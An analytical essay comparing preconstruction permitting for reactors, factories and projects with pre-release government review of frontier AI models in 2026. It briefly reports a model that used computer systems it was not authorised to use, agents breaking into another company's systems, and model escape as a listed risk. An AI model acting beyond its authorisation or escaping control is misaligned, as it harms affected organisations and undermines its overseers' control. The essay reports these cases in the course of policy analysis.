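The utility had used the two-licence system, which the Supreme Court upheld in the 1961 reactor case and which is now in Part 50 of the NRC's regulations. This system lets the NRC wait for better evidence before making its main safety decision, but momentum and hold-up are strongest at that point.

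In the same month that it licensed Shoreham, the NRC adopted an alternative called Part 52. An applicant can get approval for a site years before choosing a reactor, and a manufacturer can have a standard design certified once for use at many sites. The owner then applies for a *combined licence*, which authorises construction and, subject to one condition, operation. The NRC also reviews the emergency plan at this stage, before the owner pours any concrete for the reactor.

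The condition is a list of inspections, tests and analyses, each with a criterion that the finished plant must meet. A test might require a pump to deliver a stated flow of water. Before the owner loads fuel, the NRC must find that the plant has met every criterion. Opponents can ask for another hearing then, but only by showing that the plant has missed a criterion or will miss one. They cannot reopen the question of whether the criteria were strict enough.

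This greatly reduces hold-up by federal regulators. It should also reduce momentum, because officials have less room to be generous when checking a measured flow of water than when deciding whether there is "reasonable assurance" of safety. Some discretion remains, because someone still has to judge whether a test was good enough. At Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first US reactor to start up under a combined licence, the list had 398 items.

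Part 52 raises the opposite risk, that the NRC settles safety questions before it knows enough. The NRC approved Vogtle's combined licence in February 2012, less than a year after the Fukushima disaster. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, cast the only vote against, because the licence didn't require the owner to make the safety changes prompted by Fukushima before operating. The NRC can still order changes after it issues a combined licence, but it has to meet a demanding legal test, usually that the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public.

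A detailed approval also slows changes made in good faith. In 2012, inspectors found that the steel reinforcement for Vogtle's foundation did not match the certified design. The owner had to apply for a licence amendment before it could pour the concrete. Under Part 50, the builder would have had more freedom to adjust the design and explain the change later.

A combined licence also does not protect investors from ordinary business failure. Vogtle's two new reactors cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. In South Carolina, the owners of the V.C. Summer plant had held combined licences for five years when they abandoned two reactors in 2017, after spending about $9 billion.

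Part 53, which the NRC adopted in 2026, is a third set of rules that applicants may choose. The older rules developed around large water-cooled reactors, while Part 53 is meant for any type of reactor and relies more heavily on estimates of how likely accidents are and how much damage they would do. An applicant can still take either the two-licence or the combined route, so the momentum and hold-up risks depend mainly on which route it picks.

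Part 53 also changes how much an owner may build before getting any permit. Part 50's definition of construction covers foundations and assembly work for safety equipment and for systems such as fire protection and plant security. Clearing land, digging and putting up offices don't count as construction. This allowed TerraPower, a reactor developer, to start non-nuclear work in Wyoming in June 2024, while the NRC was still reviewing its construction permit application.

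Part 53's narrower definition leaves more of the plant outside the ban. Owners wait less, but they will have spent more by the time the NRC makes its first decision.

### "Equity in the ground"

US air-pollution law makes a similar distinction. Under the New Source Review programme, a company needs a permit before it builds a large new source of air pollution or makes a major change to an existing one. State and local agencies issue most of the permits. In areas with clean air, the permit must require the *best available control technology*, which means the largest cut in pollution that the agency finds achievable after considering cost and other effects.

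Congress created the programme in 1977 without defining when construction starts, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide. In October 1978 it considered a wastewater treatment plant that would include an incinerator for sludge. If the plant would not be built without the incinerator, the EPA said, no work could begin on any part of it before a permit was issued. Otherwise it would be "extremely difficult to deny issuance of a permit", because denial would leave the completed part idle. The agency preferred to stop construction early and avoid a "white elephant", a phrase Douglas had also used.

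That history comes from the EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), a proposal to relax the policy. A second memo in 1978 let companies plan, clear and level land, order equipment and store it on site, but not lay foundations, pave, bury pipes or build permanent storage. The EPA wrote this approach into its regulations in 1980.

The EPA then applied the rule quite strictly. In 1995 Minnesota wanted to let companies pour footings before winter. The EPA refused, reasoning that a company could make a costly investment and later argue that denying the permit or requiring better controls would unreasonably interfere with it. This worry is best known as "equity in the ground", a phrase the agency used in 1996. It warned that if companies could put unlimited equity in the ground, permitting agencies might lose some of their discretion,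 and citizens would find it harder to challenge a permit.

The ban never covered all of a company's spending. A company could order a turbine before it had a permit, though it might lose a large deposit if the permit never came. But unlike a foundation, a turbine that hasn't left the factory can often be sold to another buyer.

### The 2026 proposal

In September 2025 the EPA told officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, that they could let the chipmaker TSMC build the core and shell of a factory before it had an air permit. The May 2026 proposal would extend that approach nationwide. A company would need a permit before starting work on equipment that emits pollution, or on parts designed specifically to serve that equipment. Before getting the permit, it could build offices and utility connections, as well as foundations, walls and roofs that would suit several uses.

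Guillén (2026), in *EPA plan would let work start on data centers, power plants*, describes the proposal as part of the Trump administration's effort to speed up industrial projects, especially for AI. A data centre usually needs an air permit because of its backup generators or its own gas-fired power plant, since the computers emit nothing. If a $10 billion data centre includes a $1 billion power plant, the owner might be able to spend most of the other $9 billion before the permitting agency decides whether to grant the permit.

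The EPA argues that the Clean Air Act requires permits for sources of pollution, and that a wall or an office isn't one. It found nothing in the Act or its legislative history to suggest that Congress was worried about the balance of power between regulators and applicants. To hold up in court, the EPA's reading has to be the best one, not just a reasonable one, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes.

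Industry had been asking for this change for decades. In 2017 comments that the EPA quotes, the oil company BP said applicants would risk wasting some early work to avoid losing a construction season. The Aluminum Association wanted companies to be able to lay foundations and underground utilities at their own risk. The American Petroleum Institute wanted to go further and allow all work up to the installation of the polluting equipment.

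The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026) disputes the legal reading. The Act requires a permit to construct a "major emitting facility", and its examples are whole plants, such as refineries and steel mills. In areas with polluted air, the permitting agency must also compare alternative sites, sizes and production processes before it approves a plant. That comparison is much less useful once the walls are standing on the owner's preferred site. This seems the strongest legal objection because it concerns the location of the whole plant, so pointing out that walls don't emit doesn't answer it.

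According to EPA guidance, the agency intended to issue a final rule in 2026. National Law Review's *What’s New in New Source Review?* (2026) still listed it as a proposal in late September, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. *EPA Proposes Rule to Redefine “Begin Actual Construction”* (2026), a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, says a final rule would take effect automatically where agencies use the federal regulations, while states with their own approved programmes would have to amend them. The EPA would let states keep stricter rules.

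### Would early building weaken the permit?

The environmental groups' main practical worry is pollution controls. An agency choosing the best available technology divides the yearly cost of each control by the tons of pollution it removes. If the cost per ton is far above what similar plants have paid, the agency can choose a weaker control. It also considers the extra cost per extra ton removed when moving from one control to the next most effective.

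Suppose a pollution control costs $1 million a year and removes 200 tons a year, which works out to $5,000 a ton. Operators of similar plants have paid up to $7,000 a ton. But the company has already put up a building too small for the control, and rebuilding would add $800,000 a year to the cost.

| Situation | Yearly cost counted | Cost per ton | Likely decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing built yet | $1.0 million | $5,000 | Require the control |
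| Building up, rebuilding cost counted | $1.8 million | $9,000 | Accept a weaker control |
| Building up, rebuilding cost ignored | $1.0 million | $5,000 | Require the control |

The EPA says agencies must follow the last row. An applicant could not argue that a control is too expensive by citing money it had already spent or the cost of altering what it had built. If agencies comply, the company pays the extra $800,000 a year and the public gets the same air as before.

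But this instruction appears in the EPA's explanation of the proposal, not in the proposed regulation itself. The agency asked the public whether it should add an explicit ban on considering applicants' losses. Without one, a company could argue that the binding definition still requires the agency to consider "economic impacts and other costs", with no exception for costs the company brought on itself.

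Ignoring the cost of rebuilding would not settle every case either. The Natural Resources Defense Council gives examples in which a plant's layout affects pollution. Hot metal in a steel mill cools as it travels between processes, so a shorter route saves fuel. Equipment that removes nitrogen oxides may need a large ammonia tank and room for maintenance. At the Synthomer chemical plant in Pennsylvania, the groups say, many processes went without effective controls because there wasn't enough space to connect them to a shared control device. This is good evidence that buildings can get in the way of controls, but not that regulators give in to companies that build early.

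The two sides disagree most sharply about whether regulators would give in and approve a plant because it was already half-built. The EPA accepts that its old worry about this may have made sense in 1978, when permitting agencies were new to the job, but thinks nearly 50 years of experience have made it unnecessary. The environmental groups call this position "not credible", because the agencies gained all that experience while the ban was in force. Their reply is convincing, since agencies that have rarely had to refuse a half-built plant have had little practice at it.

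Several permitting agencies agreed with the EPA in 2020, when it published a draft of a similar policy, so the groups overstate their case when they say the EPA cites no support from such agencies. Still, an agency's confidence in its own independence is weak evidence of that independence, and the EPA offers no study of how agencies have behaved when companies built early.

The Natural Resources Defense Council also argues that the freedom to build early is worth little to a company unless it influences the permit decision. A sensible company will wait if the permit is in doubt, and it loses only a little time by waiting if approval is nearly certain. The Council concludes that the change is either pointless or works by improperly swaying the agency.

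This argument underestimates the value of time. Suppose a company spends 10 on early work, all of which it loses if the agency refuses the permit, and finishing sooner is worth 5. Starting early pays if the chance of a permit is above two in three. At 95 per cent, the expected gain is 4.75 and the expected loss is 0.5, so the company would start early even if it didn't expect to influence anybody. But neither side measured the cost of delay. The groups correctly point out that the EPA gave no evidence of how long projects wait, and the EPA asked commenters for figures on the benefits.

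The arithmetic also suggests that the most likely harm from building early is weaker permit conditions, rather than a permit for a plant the agency would otherwise have refused, because the companies that build early will mostly be those that expect approval anyway. Weaker conditions are harder for outsiders to detect.

### Study before commitment

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, is meant to counter the momentum that projects gain inside the government. Before a federal agency takes a major action that could significantly affect the environment, it must study the effects and alternatives and identify any resources it would commit irreversibly. The law doesn't forbid environmental harm, so an agency can still approve a damaging project after studying it honestly.

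Timing was the central issue in *Massachusetts v. Watt*, which a federal appeals court in Boston decided in 1983. The Interior Department planned to sell oil leases off the New England coast. It had cut its estimate of the oil there to a small fraction of the earlier figure but had not updated its environmental study. The government argued that the lease sale would do no harm by itself, because companies would need further approvals before they could drill.

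Judge Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, rejected that argument. He described the sale as a link in a "chain of bureaucratic commitment" that would become harder to undo as it grew. A new study might come too late to change the minds of officials who had already made plans, sold leases and dealt with the buyers. The court upheld an order blocking the sale.

Breyer thus treated momentum as a legal harm that a court could prevent, whereas the Supreme Court in 1961 had declined to assume that an agency would exceed its powers. But he relied on common sense about large organisations, much as Douglas had, and offered no data. His argument also concerns an agency's own commitments more than an applicant's spending.

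In 2025 the Supreme Court made it harder to use the law this way. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* was about an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah. A lower court had overturned the approval because the study didn't adequately examine the extra drilling and refining the railway might bring. The justices unanimously restored the approval. The majority told courts to defer heavily to agencies about what a study should cover, and said the agency did not have to analyse separate projects that the railway might encourage.

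The Court added that a flawed study is not automatically a reason to cancel an approval, unless the agency might have decided differently with a better one. The ruling did not overrule *Watt*, since it concerned the content of a study and not its timing. But it weakens the threat behind *Watt*, because a developer that expects to keep its approval even if the study turns out to be poor has less reason to wait for a lawsuit to end before building.

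The government has also removed a rule that addressed the problem more directly. Regulations from the White House Council on Environmental Quality barred agencies and applicants from taking steps that would limit the choice of alternatives before a study was complete. The council withdrew its regulations in 2025 and left the matter to each agency's procedures.

### Permission after the fact

European Union law also requires an environmental assessment before a government approves certain large projects. Ireland had a procedure, called retention permission, that let developers build without approval and apply for it afterwards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against this procedure in 2008. It held that governments could approve projects retroactively only in exceptional cases, and not in a way that let developers get around the rules.

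The same judgment found that Ireland had failed to ensure a proper assessment of the Derrybrien wind farm in County Galway. The developer, a subsidiary of the state-controlled electricity company ESB, had planning permission for its 70 turbines. In October 2003, construction on the deep peat set off a landslide that polluted a river and killed about 50,000 fish.

Ireland still had not carried out a proper assessment eleven years after the ruling. It argued that the permissions were now too old for anyone to challenge in court. The Court of Justice ruled in November 2019 that this did not cure the breach, and ordered Ireland to pay €5 million at once and €15,000 for each further day. In February 2022 Ireland's planning board refused to approve the wind farm retrospectively, and ESB shut it down. At that rate, the penalties had passed €17 million by then.

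The daily fine gave the government a strong reason to stop postponing the decision. Leaving the turbines alone had cost it nothing for years, but now cost about €5.5 million a year. It is hard to say how much the fine influenced the planning board, which had to consider the damage to the site.

The result was much less impressive as environmental protection. The turbines had run for about sixteen years, probably most of their useful life, and the assessment came far too late to prevent the landslide. Closing the wind farm also meant losing the clean electricity it could still have produced. The judgments are more useful as a warning to future developers and to governments that might be tempted to let them build before an assessment.

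### Making "at your own risk" credible

An authority that warns a company it is building at its own risk has a good answer to later complaints of hold-up, but such a warning didn't stop PRDC from building in 1956. EPA says its proposal should not give applicants any argument based on fairness or reliance, but a permitting agency would still have to decide on the permit with the plant half built.

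The notice is also inaccurate if somebody else would pay. Long Island's electricity customers covered much of the cost of Shoreham, and Irish taxpayers covered the Derrybrien fines. A town promised jobs also loses them when an agency refuses a permit. All these people then have a reason to ask for approval, and the owner can use their support.

NRC rules adopted in 2007 show how to strengthen the warning. An applicant can ask to start some safety-related foundation work before it has a full construction permit, but it must first submit a plan for restoring the site if the NRC refuses the permit or the applicant gives up. The applicant does the early work entirely at its own risk, and the NRC may not consider the money already spent on that work when it decides on the full permit.

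The restoration plan gives the agency a realistic alternative to approval, and a deposit would strengthen it. If a company had to set aside the cost of demolition or rebuilding before construction began, the agency could refuse the operating permit without leaving the public with an abandoned structure, even if the owner went bankrupt. The deposit would also discourage companies that were counting on leniency, because they would have to risk money on getting it.

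A legal ban on considering sunk costs is useful but hard to enforce, because an official can be lenient without mentioning money. The EPA could reduce that problem by requiring agencies to choose the pollution controls as if the site were empty, and to publish the choice before they consider what the company has built. Opponents could then see any later concession and challenge it in court.

A limit on early spending would help most with outright refusals. In the earlier example of a plant costing 100, the cost-benefit answer changed once the owner had spent 20, so a lower limit would have preserved the original decision. The EPA's line depends on whether a component emits pollution, which has little to do with its price. The agency's preference for structures with several possible uses helps, since an owner could sell or convert a plain warehouse, but a building full of specialised equipment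 would be harder to reuse.

Owners will also judge the warning by what agencies do. A few well-publicised cases of agencies making companies tear out early work would probably persuade more owners than any wording in a permit. As drafted, the EPA's proposal has no deposit, no spending limit and no binding ban on considering losses, so its warning depends almost entirely on the resolve of state and local officials.

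## Review of AI models after training and before release

In late 2026, hardly any official can block the release of a finished AI model the way a state air agency can refuse a permit to a half-built factory. Authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union test new frontier models, or demand documents about them, around the time of release. But under the published rules, a developer can go ahead if the reviewer does nothing. The U.S. government has been stricter in practice than the rules suggest.

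### Thirty days for the US government

The main American review comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review starts with a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what level of skill makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building qualifies and, if it does, can give officials access to it for up to 30 days.

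Under the order, the 30-day period comes before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", the outside organisations that get early access. The government helps choose those partners, so it can influence a limited release as well as a general one. News reports often describe the period instead as 30 days before public release.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered five would still comply with the order. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft had 90 days. Trump called off signing that version because he did not want the government to slow innovation. If a model leads the market for about four months, as GPT-5 did, a 90-day review would take up three quarters of that time and a 30-day review a quarter.

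The order's trigger is narrow. As worded, it would not cover a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The order also rules out a mandatory licence and has no provision for what happens if officials find a serious danger or run out of time.

Officials were supposed to settle such details in a separate framework. The White House had finished it by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner,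 2026).

More is known about the testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it signed more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI said then that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are good for finding out what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards, but testers need the finished product to find out how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

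### A licence in practice

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models it had already released. OpenAI was then preparing to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

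*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

The review of GPT-5.6 worked like a licence, because OpenAI waited for approval before releasing the model. The delay was 12 days, about a tenth of a four-month lead. But this is one well-documented case, and secrecy makes it hard to know how officials have treated other models. OpenAI also submitted its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, for review, and Altman described that process as "productive".

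The law does not require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. Just Security, a legal affairs site, argues that a mandatory permit would need a statute and that the courts would quickly block one imposed without it. A Harvard Law Review essay calls export-control law a strained fit for restricting models. A developer that refused to wait for a review might therefore win in court.

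A company would probably not challenge an informal government request in court, because a lawsuit could last longer than its model's lead over competitors, and the same government buys AI services and controls exports. When a company has so much to lose by refusing, an informal request can be as effective as a licensing requirement, but the company does not get the written reasons and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

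This arrangement affects momentum in two ways. Officials can hold a model back without a deadline, which gives them more time than the order does. But they have published no criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether they cleared GPT-5.6 because the tests went well or because OpenAI was losing money.

### British testers and American permission

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, has usually tested leading American models before release. It has no power to demand access to a model or stop its launch, so its influence depends on cooperation from developers and, as became clear in September 2026, from the US government.

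Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the British until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

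The order of testing matters because the time is short. If American officials used all 30 days and the developer launched on day 31, British testers would have no time to test the model before release. They could still test the public version, but any advice would come after customers had started using it.

The administration dropped the request in October. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reports that American developers could again give Britain early access without running into trouble with the White House. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when a reporter asked him how long it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

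A tester who can lose access has a reason to avoid annoying the people who grant it. Nothing in these reports suggests that the institute has softened a finding, and the September request came from a government, not from a developer it had criticised. But the institute is in a much weaker position than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could inspect a reactor without the owner's consent.

### The September accord

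On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four layers of control. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would assess both, and an independent board committee would receive the reports.

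The accord is voluntary, and its only statement on legislation is that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. None of the four layers depends on a release. An auditor's finding in March that a company's monitoring was poor would not delay an April launch unless the company chose to delay it.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. All six companies had released or announced models before any of these measures existed, so the accord can be judged only on what happens in 2027.

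### Duties in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act is legally binding, but it does not require regulators to approve frontier models before release. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and then assess and reduce serious risks.

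A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the EU's rules. Developers that sign it write a report on a model's risks before placing it on the EU market, and give the report to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. In some cases they can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later. The AI Office may therefore not start reading about the risks until the model is released.

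The Commission doesn't have to reply. It can demand more information and test the model itself. It can also restrict the model, under powers that apply mostly after release. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with yearly revenue of $70 billion, 3 per cent is $2.1 billion, several times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. A developer that is unsure it has complied can launch elsewhere first and bring the model to Europe later.

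California's law, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to publish information but does not require any official to read it before a model is released. A developer that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish a report on it no later than the day of release. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and a general safety framework.

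A large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, so a company that promised not to release a model above some level of danger would break the law by releasing one. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about one five-hundredth of the Grok 4 estimate. The developer can also change the promise, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2025 that would have banned developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, dropped that ban and follows California's approach more closely. Illinois also requires safety audits. New laws in California set up a process for validating AI auditors, which should make it harder for developers to hire unqualified ones.

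*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws up to June 2026 by the Washington research centre CSIS, finds that in general the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. Legislators have so far been willing to require developers to explain a release, but not to get permission for it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a pair of proposals from June 2026, called for the government to have legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this proposal to aircraft certification, because the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. OpenAI had published a plan eight days before Anthropic's proposals that gave the evaluator no power to block deployments.

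In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

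The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, and no other agency could suspend them. Independent evaluators would periodically examine each developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a listed kind, they would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department.

Much depends on the meaning of "imminent". A model with a 2 per cent chance of enabling an attack that kills 5,000 people has an expected death toll of 100. A judge might still decide that a 2 per cent chance of an attack at an unknown date was not imminent, and allow the release. Evaluations held on fixed dates might also miss the weeks before a launch.

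Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with support from both parties. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Their other main objection was to the evaluators, who under Anthropic's draft could certify themselves and take payment from the developer as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

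Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. That seems likely, because a developer may not rehire an auditor that fails its model, even if the fee for the first audit was fixed. But Bullock also called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done.

The draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic admitted this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company did not promise to change the threshold for blocking a model. Leading senators were preparing another bill, and by mid-October Congress had passed none of the bills.

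The following table compares the arrangements, including this proposal.

| Review | Trigger | Time before release | What the reviewer sees | Power to block | If the reviewer is silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US order and framework | NSA finds advanced cyber skills | Up to 30 days before partners get access | The model | None in law | Release may proceed, though OpenAI waited in June |
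| CAISI agreements | Developer's consent | No legal minimum | Often a model with fewer safeguards | None | Release may proceed |
| British testing | Developer's consent | No legal minimum | The model, if the developer shares it | None | Release may proceed |
| White House accord | Signing it | Not tied to release | The company's controls and monitoring | None | Release may proceed |
| EU AI Act | Usually 10²⁵ training operations | No waiting period | Risk report; the model on demand | No prior approval; later restrictions | Release may proceed |
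| California law | 10²⁶ training operations | No waiting period | A published report | None | Release may proceed |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Periodic evaluation | Not tied to release | The developer and its models | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release may proceed |

### Weeks to judge a finished model

The drug-approval studies gave some evidence that officials make worse decisions when they hurry to meet a deadline. But a drug stays off the market until the Food and Drug Administration decides, even if the agency misses its deadline. A tester with 30 days to examine an AI model is in a more difficult position, because the developer can launch after 30 days whether or not the tester has finished, and the tester's advice may then no longer matter.

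Rare behaviour is especially hard to find in that time. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks, a tester who tries 500 tasks has a 39 per cent chance of seeing it, and needs to try about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If users give the model a million tasks a day after release, it will do the dangerous thing about 1,000 times a day. Computers can run thousands of short tests overnight, but some tests require the model to work for hours on a realistic network, and somebody then has to study what it did.

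Developers also release models close together. If six developers each release a major model every two months and each review takes one month, a testing agency will have an average of three models under review. On 22 September, two companies launched three models between them. An agency with only enough staff for the average would have had to rush those reviews or skip some tests.

Rivals' releases put a different kind of pressure on testing. Suppose testers have used their 30 days and want another 14. They think there is a 5 per cent chance that they missed a fault that would cause 1,000 units of damage, and a 50 per cent chance that more tests would catch it if it exists. The extension would then prevent an expected loss of 25 units. If the public would lose 10 units by waiting, the testers should ask for the extension.

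The developer might lose 40 from the extension, but mostly to a competitor, so society as a whole would lose less than 40. The agency will hear from the developer's executives, but not from anyone speaking for the people a hidden fault might hurt. A reviewer who treats the developer's loss of 40 as society's loss from the delay will give up tests that are worth doing.

A uniform waiting period would relieve some of this pressure. If every model had to wait 30 days after submission, models would reach the market in the same order, only later. But a developer whose wait was extended would still lose customers, and a developer outside the system, perhaps in China, could gain on all the others.

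Money already spent probably matters less at this stage than future sales. The time repairs take deserves more attention. A developer can add a filter within days if testers find that a model gives dangerous answers, but may need months of further training if the fault lies in how the model pursues its goals. A reviewer under pressure will be tempted to accept a filter in both cases.

Testers can face political pressure too. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as director of CAISI after four days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Concern about conflicts of interest can be legitimate, and Burns had given up Anthropic shares to take the post. But CAISI had no permanent basis in law, so its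 next director had good reason to think the job depended on the White House's approval.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In the company's internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. For instance, it might use a computer system that nobody had told it to use. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the product of pretraining, for further training.

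This is the clearest known case of a developer stopping a frontier model after paying to train it, and good evidence against any claim that a finished model will always be released. OpenAI stopped while its rivals were moving ahead, less than a week after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5.

But the decision was cheaper than it looks. Suppose the whole model cost $500 million, $350 million for the base model and $150 million for later training. If OpenAI can reuse all of the base model, it has lost at most $150 million of its investment, plus the sales it expected from October. The real figures are not public, and a base model loses value as rivals improve.

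OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime, which it had begun rolling out on a limited basis at the start of September. It had good reason to be cautious, because that summer its agents had broken into another company's systems and regulators had opened inquiries. A second such incident could have cost it far more than a few months' sales. A smaller developer with one product, or a developer whose last model had fallen behind, would find the same decision much harder.

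OpenAI ran the tests, decided what the results meant and chose to stop, so the case did not test an outside reviewer. OpenAI knew more about the model than a government tester would have learned in 30 days, and it did not have to persuade anyone. The case suggests that good evidence of a fault can outweigh the money already spent, but it does not show what a government would do if a developer wanted to launch and the evidence was less clear.

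### Objections to mandatory approval

The most common objection to making approval compulsory is delay. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political risk analysis firm Stratfor, warns that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The 12 days that GPT-5.6 waited were worth it if officials learned anything useful. A review with no time limit, or a queue in a busy month, could cause much longer delays. Reviews therefore need a deadline and enough testers, but the risk of long delays does not justify releasing a model with unknown cyber skills unexamined.

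Foreign competition is a harder objection to answer. An American licence would not slow a Chinese developer selling elsewhere, and if that developer published its model's weights, Americans could download them. Early review would still give American companies and hospitals time to fix the weaknesses that a new model can find, unless a comparable foreign model came out first. Giving them that time is a large part of the order's stated purpose.

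The best-supported objection is secrecy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that large companies have seen the White House framework while open-source developers were mostly left out. A small developer cannot prepare for a test it knows nothing about. The government can reasonably reply that some questions in a test of hacking skills must stay secret, because developers could train a model to pass them and attackers could learn from them. But that does not explain why the government also hides which models qualify, how long a review may last or what result counts as a pass.

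Critics on both the left and the right worry about political discretion over model releases. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that any choke point, however well meant, will become a tool of political power. It would prefer that developers voluntarily share their models with CAISI a few weeks before release. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refusing the other's. It also suspects that the June action against Anthropic was related to the company's quarrel with the Pentagon.

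These critics disagree about the remedy. The voluntary approach removes the government's formal power to refuse, but the June suspension happened under a voluntary system, which suggests that officials can block a model without that power. The Center for American Progress instead wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly complains that officials acted in June without a formal test or an agreed threshold. On this evidence, a written licensing system would probably leave less room for favouritism than current practice, although a president who ignored the safeguards could still abuse it.

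The last objection is constitutional. American courts are deeply suspicious of *prior restraint*, in which the government stops speech before anyone has heard it. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get an export licence before publishing encryption software online. A panel of federal appeals judges agreed in 1999 that his source code was protected speech. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rule before the court could decide. A developer could argue that a model's weights deserve the same protection.

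The comparison with source code is imperfect because programmers read code to learn from one another, and nobody reads billions of numerical weights that way. Most frontier developers also sell access to a service instead of publishing their weights, and that service looks more like a product that the government can regulate for safety. The law on this is unsettled, but a rule against publishing weights would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than a rule about selling access.

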